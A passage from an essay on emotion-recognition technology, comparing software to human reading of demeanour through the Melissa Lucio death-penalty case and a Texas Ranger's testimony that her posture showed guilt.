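In the interview, the employer also chooses the threshold, while the applicant suffers much of the harm from a false rejection. The same can happen in the lorry if the company keeps the warnings and uses them to decide whom to dismiss. A false alarm then does the driver far more than 1 unit of harm, and the argument for a low threshold no longer holds.

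Consent does less to justify emotion recognition at work than in an app that someone chose to install. An applicant who can refuse the camera only by giving up the job has little choice, which is a good reason for the EU's ban to make no exception for consent.

### When a person reads the signs

A defender of the software could reply that people infer emotions from faces all the time, with less scrutiny. An interviewer may reject someone for looking bored, and neither the EU ban nor the California ban prevents this. Barrett and colleagues report that American security and FBI agents were trained to look for the predicted facial configurations, and that courts treat reading a defendant's emotions as part of a fair trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy of the Supreme Court wrote of the need to "know the heart and mind of the offender".

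Melissa Lucio's case shows how much can depend on such a reading. Her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, died in Texas in February 2007. Lucio told the police that Mariah had fallen down some stairs two days earlier. Officers questioned her for about five hours that night, and around 3 a.m. Texas Ranger Victor Escalon gave her a doll and asked her to hit it, according to The 19th (2022).

At the 2008 trial, Escalon told the jury that Lucio had kept her head down, slouched and avoided the investigator's eyes. He said she was ashamed and that he could tell from her posture and gaze that "she did something". He testified that honest suspects get upset and ask for a lawyer, and that the difference between guilty and innocent suspects is "black and white". His testimony appears in the 138th Judicial District Court of Cameron County's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, which the trial judge,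 Arturo Nelson, issued in 2024.

Escalon inferred shame from Lucio's posture, then a crime from the shame. Even if the first inference was right, the second didn't follow. Lucio had admitted not taking Mariah to a doctor after the fall, and a mother could feel deeply ashamed of that without having hit her child. Lucio could also have been exhausted, grieving or afraid of the men questioning her.

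Lucio's lawyers wanted an expert to testify that her demeanour reflected submission to aggressive male authority figures, but the court refused. The jury convicted her and she was sentenced to death. The psychologist Saul Kassin notes in *False Confessions* that she had denied the accusation more than a hundred times, and that cues like posture and eye contact do not help tell truth from lies.

The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals stopped Lucio's execution in April 2022, two days before it was scheduled. The court did not decide whether she was innocent, but sent four claims back to the trial court, including one about false testimony. In 2024, Nelson found that she was "actually innocent" and that Escalon's testimony about her demeanour was false. Nelson based the second finding on a sworn statement by Barrett. Barrett has her own theory to defend, but the research on deception that Kassin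 cites doesn't depend on that theory. Much of the ruling concerned other evidence, including medical testimony and statements by Lucio's other children that prosecutors had withheld.

On 24 September 2026, the appeals court rejected the finding of innocence by five votes to four (ABC News, *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*, 2026). It declined to adopt any of Nelson's findings, which it considered one-sided and often unsupported (Runnels, *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down*, 2026). The court therefore did not endorse Nelson's conclusion about the Ranger's testimony, but rejecting all the findings together is not a ruling that posture reveals guilt. Lucio remains on death row, and her lawyers plan to go to the federal courts.

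The case supports the point that human judgment is no safe alternative to software. Escalon was confident, but nobody had measured how often he was wrong. Software would not have helped, though. It could have accurately recorded that Lucio's head was down, but it could not have determined whether she was ashamed or exhausted, or whether any shame was about a missed doctor's visit or a killing. Lucio's lawyers could at least question Escalon about his reasoning in front of the jury, which they could not have done with a software score.
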